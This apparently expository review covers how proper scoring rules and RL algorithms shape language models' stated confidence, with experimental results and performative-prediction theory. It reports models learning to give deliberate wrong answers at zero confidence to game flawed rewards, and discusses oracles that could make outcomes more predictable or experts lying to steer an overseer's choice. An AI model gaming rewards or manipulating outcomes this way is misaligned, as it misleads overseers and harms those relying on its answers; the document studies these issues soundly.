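Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack information it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The training algorithm normally rescales rewards within each group of sampled answers, but they left out part of that step because it can interfere with calibration.

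They tested the model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs included, and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
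| Right or wrong, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%, well within the margin of error of about three points. A separate confidence model did almost as well there, but it requires training and running two large models instead of one.

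A model can achieve a low calibration error just by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time, like the forecaster who always says 0.3. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards scored 0.5, which is no better than chance. The RLCR model scored 0.69, so its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though far from reliably.

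The reward contributed more than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its analysis, its calibration error rose only to 0.09. When they asked the right-or-wrong model to write one, its error fell only to 0.34. RLCR also lowered calibration error on other models, by varying amounts. The error was 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, compared with 0.38 under the right-or-wrong reward, and 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.36. A separate run of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems gave 0.10 compared with 0.26, at almost the same accuracy.

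On unfamiliar material the results are much weaker, and the average calibration error of 0.21 combines overconfidence on some datasets with underconfidence on others. On SimpleQA the RLCR model answered 12.1% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.34. Most of that error must be overconfidence, because with accuracy that low the model had little room to be underconfident. On CommonsenseQA it answered 91.3% correctly with an error of 0.30, so by the same reasoning it must have been mostly underconfident there. A model would behave this way if it had partly learned the success rate on its training questions and applied it to other subjects. The right-or-wrong model had an error of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but that was because it always reported high confidence and was usually right on that dataset.

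RLCR also does not make a model's confidences consistent across different answers to the same question. If only one answer is right, those confidences should sum to at most 1. On HotpotQA the sums clustered around 1, but on other datasets they were often higher. The reward scores one answer at a time, so it never directly penalises a model for giving high confidence to two contradictory answers.

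### When a wrong answer pays better

Damani and colleagues built a small prediction game to test whether a model would exploit the flaw in the log score. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. When rewarded for correctness plus the log score, the model learned to answer −1 with confidence 0 almost every time. When trained with RLCR, it made real predictions, 34.4% of them right, with a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score kept most of its accuracy, and the researchers saw no sign of deliberate errors.

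Tan and colleagues did find such errors on ordinary datasets, and worked out which rewards invite them. They consider any reward that pays f(r) for a right answer and g(r) for a wrong one, where both are smooth functions of the stated confidence. Honesty is an optimal strategy, and a better answer never pays less than a worse one, exactly when three conditions hold:

1. f′(r)/(r − 1) = g′(r)/r for every r between 0 and 1.
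2. This common value, h(r), is never positive.
3. As r approaches 0, f(r) is at least as large as g(r).

The equality comes from setting the derivative of the expected reward, pf(r) + (1 − p)g(r), with respect to r to zero at r = p. The sign of h makes this point a maximum and ensures that f never decreases and g never increases as confidence rises. The last condition stops the model from gaining by being wrong. An honest model's expected reward changes with its chance of being right at the rate f(p) − g(p). If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence, it also does at every higher confidence, so this rate is never negative. If h is strictly negative, the honest report is the only optimal one, and an answer that is more likely to be right always earns a higher expected reward.

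The right-or-wrong reward satisfies all three conditions only in the weak sense, because it ignores the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues also show that every reward meeting the conditions is a weighted average of Kalai and co-authors' exams, plus a fixed amount for right answers and an equal or smaller one for wrong answers.

Adding a Brier score with weight k to the reward for correctness gives a total reward of x − k(x − r)², where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the model's stated confidence. At a confidence of 0, a right answer receives 1 − k and a wrong one receives 0. The reward is therefore safe only if k is at most 1, because a larger k would reward a wrong answer more than a right one at that confidence. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest value that meets this condition. The table gives the expected rewards for a model with a 0.3 chance of being right.

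| Reward | Honest attempt, confidence 0.3 | Deliberate error, confidence 0 | Chance of being right above which an attempt pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | 0 | about 0.65 |
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | 0 | never |
| Log score alone | −0.61 | 0 | never |

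With the doubled weight, an honest attempt earns 0.3 for correctness on average and loses 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 on the Brier term, for a net loss of 0.12. A model that has learned this should answer the questions it finds easy and give up on the rest. The problem may not show up in overall accuracy, since the model can improve on easy questions while it abandons hard ones.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, a smaller relative of the model above, with each of these rewards on four datasets. Their modified HotpotQA questions show the effect best. Easy questions included both relevant sources, medium ones included only one and hard ones included neither.

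| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier weight reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The log score reduced accuracy more at every level, as its higher break-even point would suggest. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Without any reward for correctness, accuracy was at most 0.03% on every dataset.

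The theory does not predict how often a model will give up in a particular training run. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both the doubled Brier weight and the log score reduced accuracy to almost zero. The incentive alone does not explain so large a drop, since a model should still attempt any problem it is confident of solving. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to give up on some questions and then began giving up on all of them. On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, the doubled weight had almost no effect, even though the model solved only about a third of the hard problems and so should have earned more reward by abandoning many of them. A flawed reward may therefore look harmless on one dataset and destroy a model's accuracy on another.

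Giving a log score a small weight and keeping stated confidences away from zero can make it safe in practice. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19, and the lowest confidence the model could state was 1/202. At a stated confidence below 1/203, the model would have gained by lowering its chance of being right, but it could not go that low. Its accuracy stayed close to that of the model rewarded only for correctness.

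Meeting the conditions does not guarantee good training either, because the theorem identifies the best strategy but a training run may not find it. If every threshold in the exams carries equal weight, the reward is r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. This reward meets the conditions strictly and penalizes overconfidence severely, which may suit an overseer who fears confident mistakes more than hesitant right answers. With this reward, accuracy stayed within about three points of the right-or-wrong model's on three of the four datasets, but on DeepMath-103K it fell from 53% to 33% on easy problems and from 42% to 29% on hard ones.

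Whether giving up is a fault depends on what the model is for. Tan and colleagues note that abstaining may be more responsible than guessing where falsehoods do harm. An overseer who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t could set the Brier weight to 1/(1 − t), which puts the break-even point between answering and giving up at t. But "Unknown" and an invented name earn the same reward if the grader marks both wrong and the model gives both a confidence of 0. A user who reads the answer and overlooks the confidence would be much better off with "Unknown". Rewarding abstention explicitly, as Kalai and co-authors do, would be safer.

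### Fixing the answer before scoring the confidence

Another way to protect the answer is to exclude it from the training signal. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) treats confidence as a bet on an answer the model has already given. After answering, the model receives the question and its own answer as fixed text and states a confidence from 0 to 10. The algorithm trains only this second step, with the log score as the reward.

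Reporting a higher confidence r increases both the possible gain and the possible loss. Raising r from 0.6 to 0.9 adds about 0.41 to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts about 1.39 if it is wrong, so it increases the expected reward only when p is above roughly 0.77. The reward function limits how close r can get to 0 or 1, because the log score could otherwise be infinite. This slightly weakens the incentive to report honestly when p is very close to 0 or 1.

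Since the answer is already fixed, the model cannot gain by choosing one that is sure to be wrong. The fixed-question assumption holds by design, and the log score can be used without any reward for correctness. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Before training, the model answered about 63% correctly, with a calibration error of 0.35. Sampling several answers and measuring how often they agreed reduced the error to 0.11 without any training, but required running the model many times. They report that their training substantially improved calibration, including on medical and common-sense questions the model had not trained on.

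However, this reward does nothing to improve the answers. Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation. They took a model already trained with right-or-wrong rewards and applied the Brier score only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, and the calibration error was 0.08, higher than RLCR's 0.03. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other, or that the already trained model was a poor starting point, but a single comparison is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

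Separate training signals can still work together in one system. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) built a diagnostic system in which one agent repeatedly names the most likely of four abdominal diseases and states its confidence. This agent learns the diagnosis from labelled examples and the confidence from the log-score reward. A second agent uses both to decide whether to order another test or commit to a diagnosis, so poorly calibrated confidence could lead to an unnecessary test or a premature diagnosis. The two agents share one set of parameters, so training either one also changes the other.

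### Confidence in passing the grader

RLCR and Rewarding Doubt both make it optimal for a model to state its honest estimate of the chance that the grader will accept its answer, which is not always the chance that the answer is right. One HotpotQA question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. The grader required an exact match and would have rejected this answer, though many people would accept it. An honest model has to lower its confidence to account for the exact-match rule, so its confidence will look too low to anyone who reads it as the chance that the model is right about Sernas.

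The graders differ between these experiments. Tan and colleagues accepted a HotpotQA answer if a measure of its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.7, while Rewarding Doubt used a similar measure with a cutoff of 0.5 for TriviaQA, so the same answer could warrant different confidence under each. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because errors by the automatic checker could destabilise training. When a grader makes systematic mistakes, training rewards the answers it wrongly accepts, and an honest model states high confidence in them.

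## How the training algorithm can change the incentive

A model may not report honestly even with a proper reward and a reliable grader. The training algorithm compares and rescales the scores before using them, and if this step makes a proper reward improper, the faithful-training assumption fails. The best-documented case is a division step in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge and Liang, 2026) calls the de facto standard.

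### One division in GRPO

GRPO turns scores into an update in five steps:

1. The model produces a group of outputs for the same question, each with its own reasoning and its own stated probability.
2. The reward function scores every output.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's scores, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
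5. It makes outputs with positive results more probable and outputs with negative results less probable, in proportion to the size of the result.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7, the reward is the Brier score, and a group has two outputs, one reporting 0.7 and the other 0.9.

| | If yes | If no | Average at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for reporting 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
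| Score for reporting 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| The 0.9 report after subtracting the mean | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| The 0.9 report after also dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

On average, training correctly discourages the exaggerated report after step 3 but encourages it after step 4. The Brier score deters exaggeration because the occasional loss is much larger than the frequent gain, but the division in step 4 makes them the same size. In a group of two, the division preserves only which report scored higher. Larger groups keep more information, but the bias remains.

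*AlphaBet*, the forecasting paper that distinguishes the information gap from the reporting gap, gives the general result. Subtracting the mean does not change the average direction of the update. It only shrinks the update by a factor of 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, because each output's own score is part of the mean. Dividing gives each outcome a weight inversely proportional to its reward spread, which is how much the scores of the model's possible reports would vary if that outcome occurred. If σ₁ is the spread after a yes and σ₀ the spread after a no, and the tiny constant is negligible, training pushes the report towards

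(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

instead of p. With a belief of 0.7 and spreads of 0.1 after a yes and 0.2 after a no, the weights are 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the target is 7/8.5, or about 0.82. The target equals the belief only if the two spreads are equal.

The error also compounds during training. When the reports in a group cluster closely around some number r, the spreads under any smooth, strictly proper rule are in the ratio (1 − r) to r. The formula then gives a target whose odds are the odds of the belief multiplied by the odds of the current report. For a belief of 0.7, reports near 0.7 give a target of about 0.84, reports near 0.84 give one of about 0.93, and so on towards certainty. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found the same feedback in simulations. The bias was negligible while the model's reports were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it grew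 as the reports became more confident.

*AlphaBet* shows that, with more than two outcomes, the division can make a forecast overconfident, flatten it, or shift probability between outcomes. It sharpens the forecast if the likelier outcomes have the smaller spreads. The proof covers a single moment in training and a very large group of outputs, all based on the same evidence and scored against the same outcome. It does not directly cover a group of different answers to a mathematics problem, some right and some wrong.

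### What the division did in training

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions, divided into 20 categories that each had their own fixed chance of a yes. A minimal model learned to state a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category, with the log score as its reward. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a large gene-editing experiment. The model had to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity.

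The experiments compared GRPO, with and without division by the standard deviation of the group's scores, to two other algorithms, RLOO and PPO. Both subtract a baseline from each output's score. In RLOO, the baseline is the mean score of the other outputs in the group, and in PPO it is the score predicted by a second, separately trained model.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, simulation | Accuracy, genes |
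|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

In the simulation, training with ordinary GRPO led to reports of 0.99 for every category with a chance above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of one half a report falls, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In the gene experiment, the average score on validation questions began to fall early in training, and that drop would have revealed the problem.

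These algorithms also clip the policy ratio to limit how far one batch of outputs can change the model. Bereket and Leskovec found that clipping did not harm calibration, even with very tight limits.

*AlphaBet* tested the division on a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searches a news archive and then gives a probability for each possible outcome of an event. The model trained on 1,028 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and could search only articles published by the date of each forecast. The main runs left out the division. On later events from the Forecast-Dojo benchmark, training raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and cut the Brier loss, summed over all outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better). Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771.

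In a controlled comparison partway through training, models rewarded with the Brier score had a loss of 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Models rewarded with the log score had losses of 0.779 and 0.687. The Brier-score gap overstates the effect on probabilities, because the run with the division produced 121 unusable forecasts out of 3,188, compared with 3 without it, and each received the worst possible score. The log-score runs are a fairer test because they had only 10 and 13. In those runs, the model trained with the division forecast worse than it had before training. Among forecasts usable in both runs, removing the division significantly improved the probabilities, while accuracy did not differ significantly. The division mostly harmed calibration, and the forecasts were too confident.

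### Missing evidence and misreported evidence

*AlphaBet* proves that, under a strictly proper score, a model's average shortfall from the best forecast the archive supports equals the information gap, which comes from missing evidence, plus the reporting gap, which comes from misreporting the evidence it has. Suppose the articles a model has read support a forecast of 0.7, while the full archive would support 0.9 in half of such cases and 0.5 in the rest. If the model reports 0.8, its average loss compared with the full-archive forecast is (0.1² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.05. Of this, 0.2² = 0.04 comes from the missing articles and 0.1² = 0.01 from reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7.

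To measure the two parts, the researchers saved the articles the model found before training and those it found after. They gave both sets to the untrained and trained versions of the model, without letting either version search further.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
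| Trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

With the same articles, the trained version's Brier loss was about 0.06 lower than the untrained version's. Better articles reduced the loss by about 0.015, and they also helped two models from other developers. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the model turned evidence into probabilities. A model that misinterprets its evidence but honestly reports its conclusion also has a reporting gap, so this result does not mean the untrained model was hiding what it believed.

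### What the division is for

Removing the division takes no extra computation, and RLOO adds little or none, whereas PPO needs a second model. But removing the division may slow learning. Ge and Liang show that dividing by the standard deviation adapts the step size to each question, and they prove that this speeds up convergence under mild conditions. In their experiments on mathematics problems with 7-billion-parameter models, however, they found no statistically significant difference between normalization methods.

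Without the division, unusually large rewards also keep their full size and can destabilize training. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which dropped the division because it encourages overconfidence, notes that large rewards are less of a problem with the Brier score, which is bounded. The forecasting group Mantic also dropped the division when it trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, as described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026). Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score. The model's forecasting score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. This put the model marginally ahead of the leading general models in the comparison.

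### Limiting the log score

Developers who use the log score have to keep it from reaching minus infinity, and how they do so can change which report scores best. *AlphaBet*'s log-score runs treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when it was assigned to the outcome that occurred. A model that reports 0 for a rare event therefore loses no more than one that reports 0.001 if the event happens, and scores slightly better if it doesn't. Reporting 0 is the best strategy for any belief below about 0.0027, which is well above the 0.001 floor. At a belief of 0.002, the expected score is −0.0144 for the honest report and −0.0138 for a report of 0.

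Bani-Harouni and colleagues limit the report instead, so a model whose belief is very close to 0 or 1 gets the same score for any report in that range and gains nothing by exaggerating to certainty. Either way, the overseer loses the log score's main advantage, its ability to distinguish very small probabilities.

### Confidence in a few fixed numbers

Language models write in tokens, so a stated confidence has to come from a limited list. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score to this case. After the model has answered, their method reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each confidence token i, from 0 to N, and computes the loss

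Σ qᵢ (x − i/N)²,

where x is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the average Brier loss over all the confidences the model might state. The expected loss is linear in the qᵢ, so putting all the probability on a single token minimizes it, and the best token is the one closest to the model's chance of being right. With percentages, the rounding error is at most half a point. On a scale from 0 to 9, a model with a 0.7 chance of being right should say 6, which stands for 0.67. A chance of one in a thousand becomes 0 on both scales.

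Because the loss is an exact formula, the method trains on it directly and needs no group of sampled outputs. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, when the right answer is known, training directly on a proper score reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the sampling noise. Training ConfTuner on 2,000 examples took four minutes on four GPUs. Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04, but its accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2%.

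The theorem describes the optimum, which training does not always reach. With the 0-to-9 scale, Ministral-8B's calibration error fell from 0.68 to 0.10, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. Rounding can account for at most 0.06, so most of Qwen's remaining error must have come from the training.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that sampling the confidence as text also raises the expected Brier loss, because any randomness in the report adds its variance to that loss. A model that says 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half loses 0.01 more on average than one that always says 0.7. The model could avoid this loss and still use many different numbers across questions, but Fan and colleagues found that in practice its reports collapse to a few values, even after training with RLCR, the reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. *On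 the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reduces the clustering with an extra round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In one case, this raised the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy on mathematical tasks from 0.62 to 0.98.

Fan and colleagues instead reserve two tokens and use their relative probability as the confidence, which can be any number between 0 and 1 and can be trained directly. They report the best accuracy and calibration among the methods they compared on mathematics and code. To reduce noise, however, they train the confidence towards a mixture of the answer's correctness and the group's average, so this fix also departs from strict propriety. With equal weights and a large group, if the model gets a question right half the time, an answer with a 0.9 chance of being right would be trained towards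 a confidence of 0.7.

### Calibration on unfamiliar tasks

A scoring rule rewards honest reports only on the questions used in training, and calibration only partly carries over to other tasks. Training Llama with ConfTuner on HotpotQA reduced its average calibration error on four other datasets from 0.23 to 0.13, which was still about three times its error on HotpotQA. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on grade-school mathematics instead, its error on mathematics fell from 0.13 to 0.08, but its error on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.04 after training on HotpotQA.

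Other methods show a similar pattern. *CALIBER* (2026) trains on mathematics and elicits a confidence both before and after the model reasons. It improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but treats the obscure facts of SimpleQA as a more extreme shift from its training data. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) adds a calibration term to GRPO and reports that this removed the extreme overconfidence on unfamiliar datasets too, though fine-tuning on labelled examples was sometimes better calibrated.

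Reading confidence from a model's internal activations has not solved the problem either. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained confidence detectors in one domain and tested them in another, using factual recall, logic and mathematics. The improvements were highly inconsistent, which suggests that these models have no single internal confidence signal that works across subjects.

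## Predictions that change what they predict

The honesty guarantee assumes that a report does not change the outcome. This assumption holds when a developer scores a model on facts, or on events that were over before training began. It can fail once people read the model's forecasts and act on them. A warning of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads, and a gloomy economic forecast may change what investors do. Researchers call such forecasts performative predictions. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it.

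### Reports that are true once made

Let f(r) be the probability of an event once an agent has publicly reported r. The report is a fixed point if f(r) = r, meaning that it is true once made. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty, because f(r) is what a well-informed agent believes after reporting r.

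Suppose that forecasts of a shortage prompt people to stock up, so that a report of r makes the probability of a shortage p = 0.3 + 0.5r. The only fixed point, where the report equals the probability it produces, is 0.6. The expected Brier loss is the sum of p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event, and (p − r)², which comes from misreporting.

| Report r | Resulting probability p | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from misreporting | Expected Brier score |
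|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

The agent gets its best expected score by reporting that a shortage is certain, although the shortage then has a probability of only 0.8. Exaggerating slightly, by reporting 0.62 instead of 0.6, adds only 0.0001 to the loss from misreporting but removes 0.0021 from the loss from uncertainty, because the shortage becomes a little more predictable.

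The same calculation works for any smooth, strictly proper rule. If G(p) is the expected score of an honest report when nothing depends on it, an agent that reports r now expects G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r). Setting the slope of this to zero shows that an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − f(r) = f′(r) · G′(r)/G″(r).

The report is therefore a fixed point only if it has no influence at the margin or if G is flat there, as it is for the Brier score at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that an optimal report in the interior is a fixed point is zero.

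There may also be several fixed points. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the probability of a bank run, and readers withdraw their money accordingly. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate once published. Under the Brier score, however, the AI maximizes its expected score by reporting 1, which makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected score of −0.054. An accurate report of 0.1 would probably spare the bank, but it has a lower expected score of −0.09.

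Sometimes a forecast affects the outcome in such a way that no forecast can match the resulting probability. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, extra care lowers the risk from 90% to 20%, so any forecast above 70% is too high and any other forecast is too low. A forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected score, but it means these patients don't get the extra care.

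### Bringing reports closer to the truth

The gap between an optimal report and the resulting probability depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, G′(r)/G″(r) is r − 1/2, so the gap is at most half the slope of f. If each extra percentage point in the report raises the event's probability by a tenth of a point, the report is off by at most five percentage points.

For yes-or-no questions, the overseer can make the gap as small as desired if the influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with exponential rules. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere, so a large K keeps the gap small. In the shortage example, setting K = 50 lowers the best report from 1.0 to 0.62, and the shortage then has a probability of 0.61.

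The drawback is that the agent's incentive becomes very uneven. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to G″, which at K = 50 is about 4,000 times as large at a probability of 2/3 as at 1/2. A model trained with such a rule might forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps the gap small has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The rule still favours some fixed points over others. In the bank example, an exponential rule of this form favours a forecast near 0.9, and its mirror image favours one near 0.1.

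With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence is small, the smallest error a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. In simulations with the Brier score and five outcomes, the researchers generated 1,000 random influence functions and found the best report for 948 of them. On average, these reports were 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point. The random functions probably give forecasts much more influence than most real forecasts have, so these averages don't show how large the errors would be in practice.

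*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) instead scores only the misreporting. The overseer estimates the divergence between the report r and the probability p that it produced, and penalizes the agent by that amount. For a yes-or-no question, two independent outcomes x₁ and x₂ under the same report are enough, because (r − x₁)(r − x₂) averages to (r − p)². In the shortage example, this penalty is zero on average only if the agent reports 0.6, and the agent gains nothing from a more predictable world. However, an overseer who publishes a forecast of one election can't use this two-outcome estimate, because the election has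 only one result.

An agent can also reach a fixed point without any special rule if its training treats outcomes as given. Suppose the developer publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, trains the model to match that frequency, and repeats. In the shortage example, a report of 0.5 produces a frequency of 0.55, a report of 0.55 produces 0.575, and the reports approach 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this procedure and several related ones lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. The starting forecast can determine which fixed point they reach. In the bank example, a forecast that starts just above 0.6 drifts to 0.9, and one that starts just below drifts to 0.1. In the intensive care example, the forecasts keep swinging between 20% and 90%.

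### The gain from a predictable world

The worry for AI safety is that a capable predictor would improve its score by making the world easier to predict. Some researchers have proposed building oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, as a safer alternative to systems that pursue goals. But a strictly proper score gives an oracle something like a goal, because its expected score rises as outcomes become more certain. Hudson mentions effects on inflation, crime and healthcare, and in the worst case on human survival, since "a dead human is more predictable than a live one".

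An oracle that answers in sentences can influence people in far more ways than one that states a single number. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that such an oracle could phrase its answer so that it becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who ask about future dangers, however, want a warning that leads them to prevent what it predicts. A forecast can also affect its own outcome in market making, a proposal in which a model predicts a person's final opinion and may sway that opinion by doing so.

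How likely a model is to exploit its influence depends on how developers train it. *AlphaBet* trained its forecasting model on already resolved questions, so the model's reports could not affect the outcomes. Reinforcement learning on live, published forecasts would be riskier, because it rewards a report for its score whether the model foresaw the outcome or caused it. Hudson lists other ways a model could come to exploit its influence. A model might search for the prediction with the highest expected score, either by design or because it learned to. Developers or markets might keep whichever systems score best. A model trained only on historical data might carry over a general drive for accuracy to situations where it can influence the outcome.

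### Predictions that decide what people do

One way to remove the influence is to ask for a separate prediction for each possible response. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a Covid-19 forecast, where officials impose social distancing if they expect many cases, which then prevents those cases. No single forecast can be right, but the pair "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the officials do, because the forecast affects case numbers only through their decision.

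Even when a correct answer exists, a proper scoring rule may not elicit it. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.1. An expert knows this, and the overseer takes whichever action the expert rates higher. The overseer uses the Brier rule to score only the prediction about that action, because nobody sees what the other would have done. If the expert is honest, the overseer takes A and the expert's expected score is −0.25. If the expert reports B honestly but claims that A has a 0.05 chance of success, the overseer takes B and the expert's expected score is −0.09. The lie raises the expert's expected score by 0.16 and lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1. Nobody can check the claim about A against an outcome, because the overseer never tries A.

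The same incentive would harm patients in the intensive care unit. An honest prediction has an expected score of −0.09 for a patient without extra care and −0.16 for one with it, so the expert gains by claiming that extra care raises the risk above 90%. Hudson recounts a general result, proved by Othman and Sandholm in 2010, that no symmetric rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can secure reliable advice from a single expert if the overseer always takes the best-looking action.

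### Randomizing the decision

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, show that the overseer can restore strict honesty by giving every action some chance of being taken. In the simplest form of the payment, if the overseer takes action i, which had probability Dᵢ, the expert receives its ordinary score for that action divided by Dᵢ. The probabilities cancel in expectation, so the expert earns the sum of its scores for all the actions, whichever one its report favours.

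If the overseer takes the better-looking action 99% of the time, an honest expert's expected score is −0.25 − 0.09 = −0.34. If the expert instead reports 0.05 for A, the overseer usually takes B, but the expert's expected score falls to about −0.54 because scores from the rare trials of A are multiplied by 100.

The drawback is that the overseer must sometimes take an action that looks bad. That may be acceptable for advertising campaigns, but nobody should risk a catastrophe to keep an adviser honest. An expert that expects the overseer to back out also has no reason to be honest about the catastrophic option. Lowering the chance of the bad action makes the payments larger and more erratic. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

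### Giving the expert a share in success

The overseer can instead reward the expert for the result. Chen and Kash describe Othman and Sandholm's rule for doing this, which has the same formula as the RLCR reward for language models but applies it to actions instead of answers. The reward is 2r − r² after a success and −r² after a failure, where r is the predicted chance of success for the action taken. An honest expert expects a reward of 0.25 if the overseer takes action A and 0.01 if it takes action B, so the expert now prefers A.

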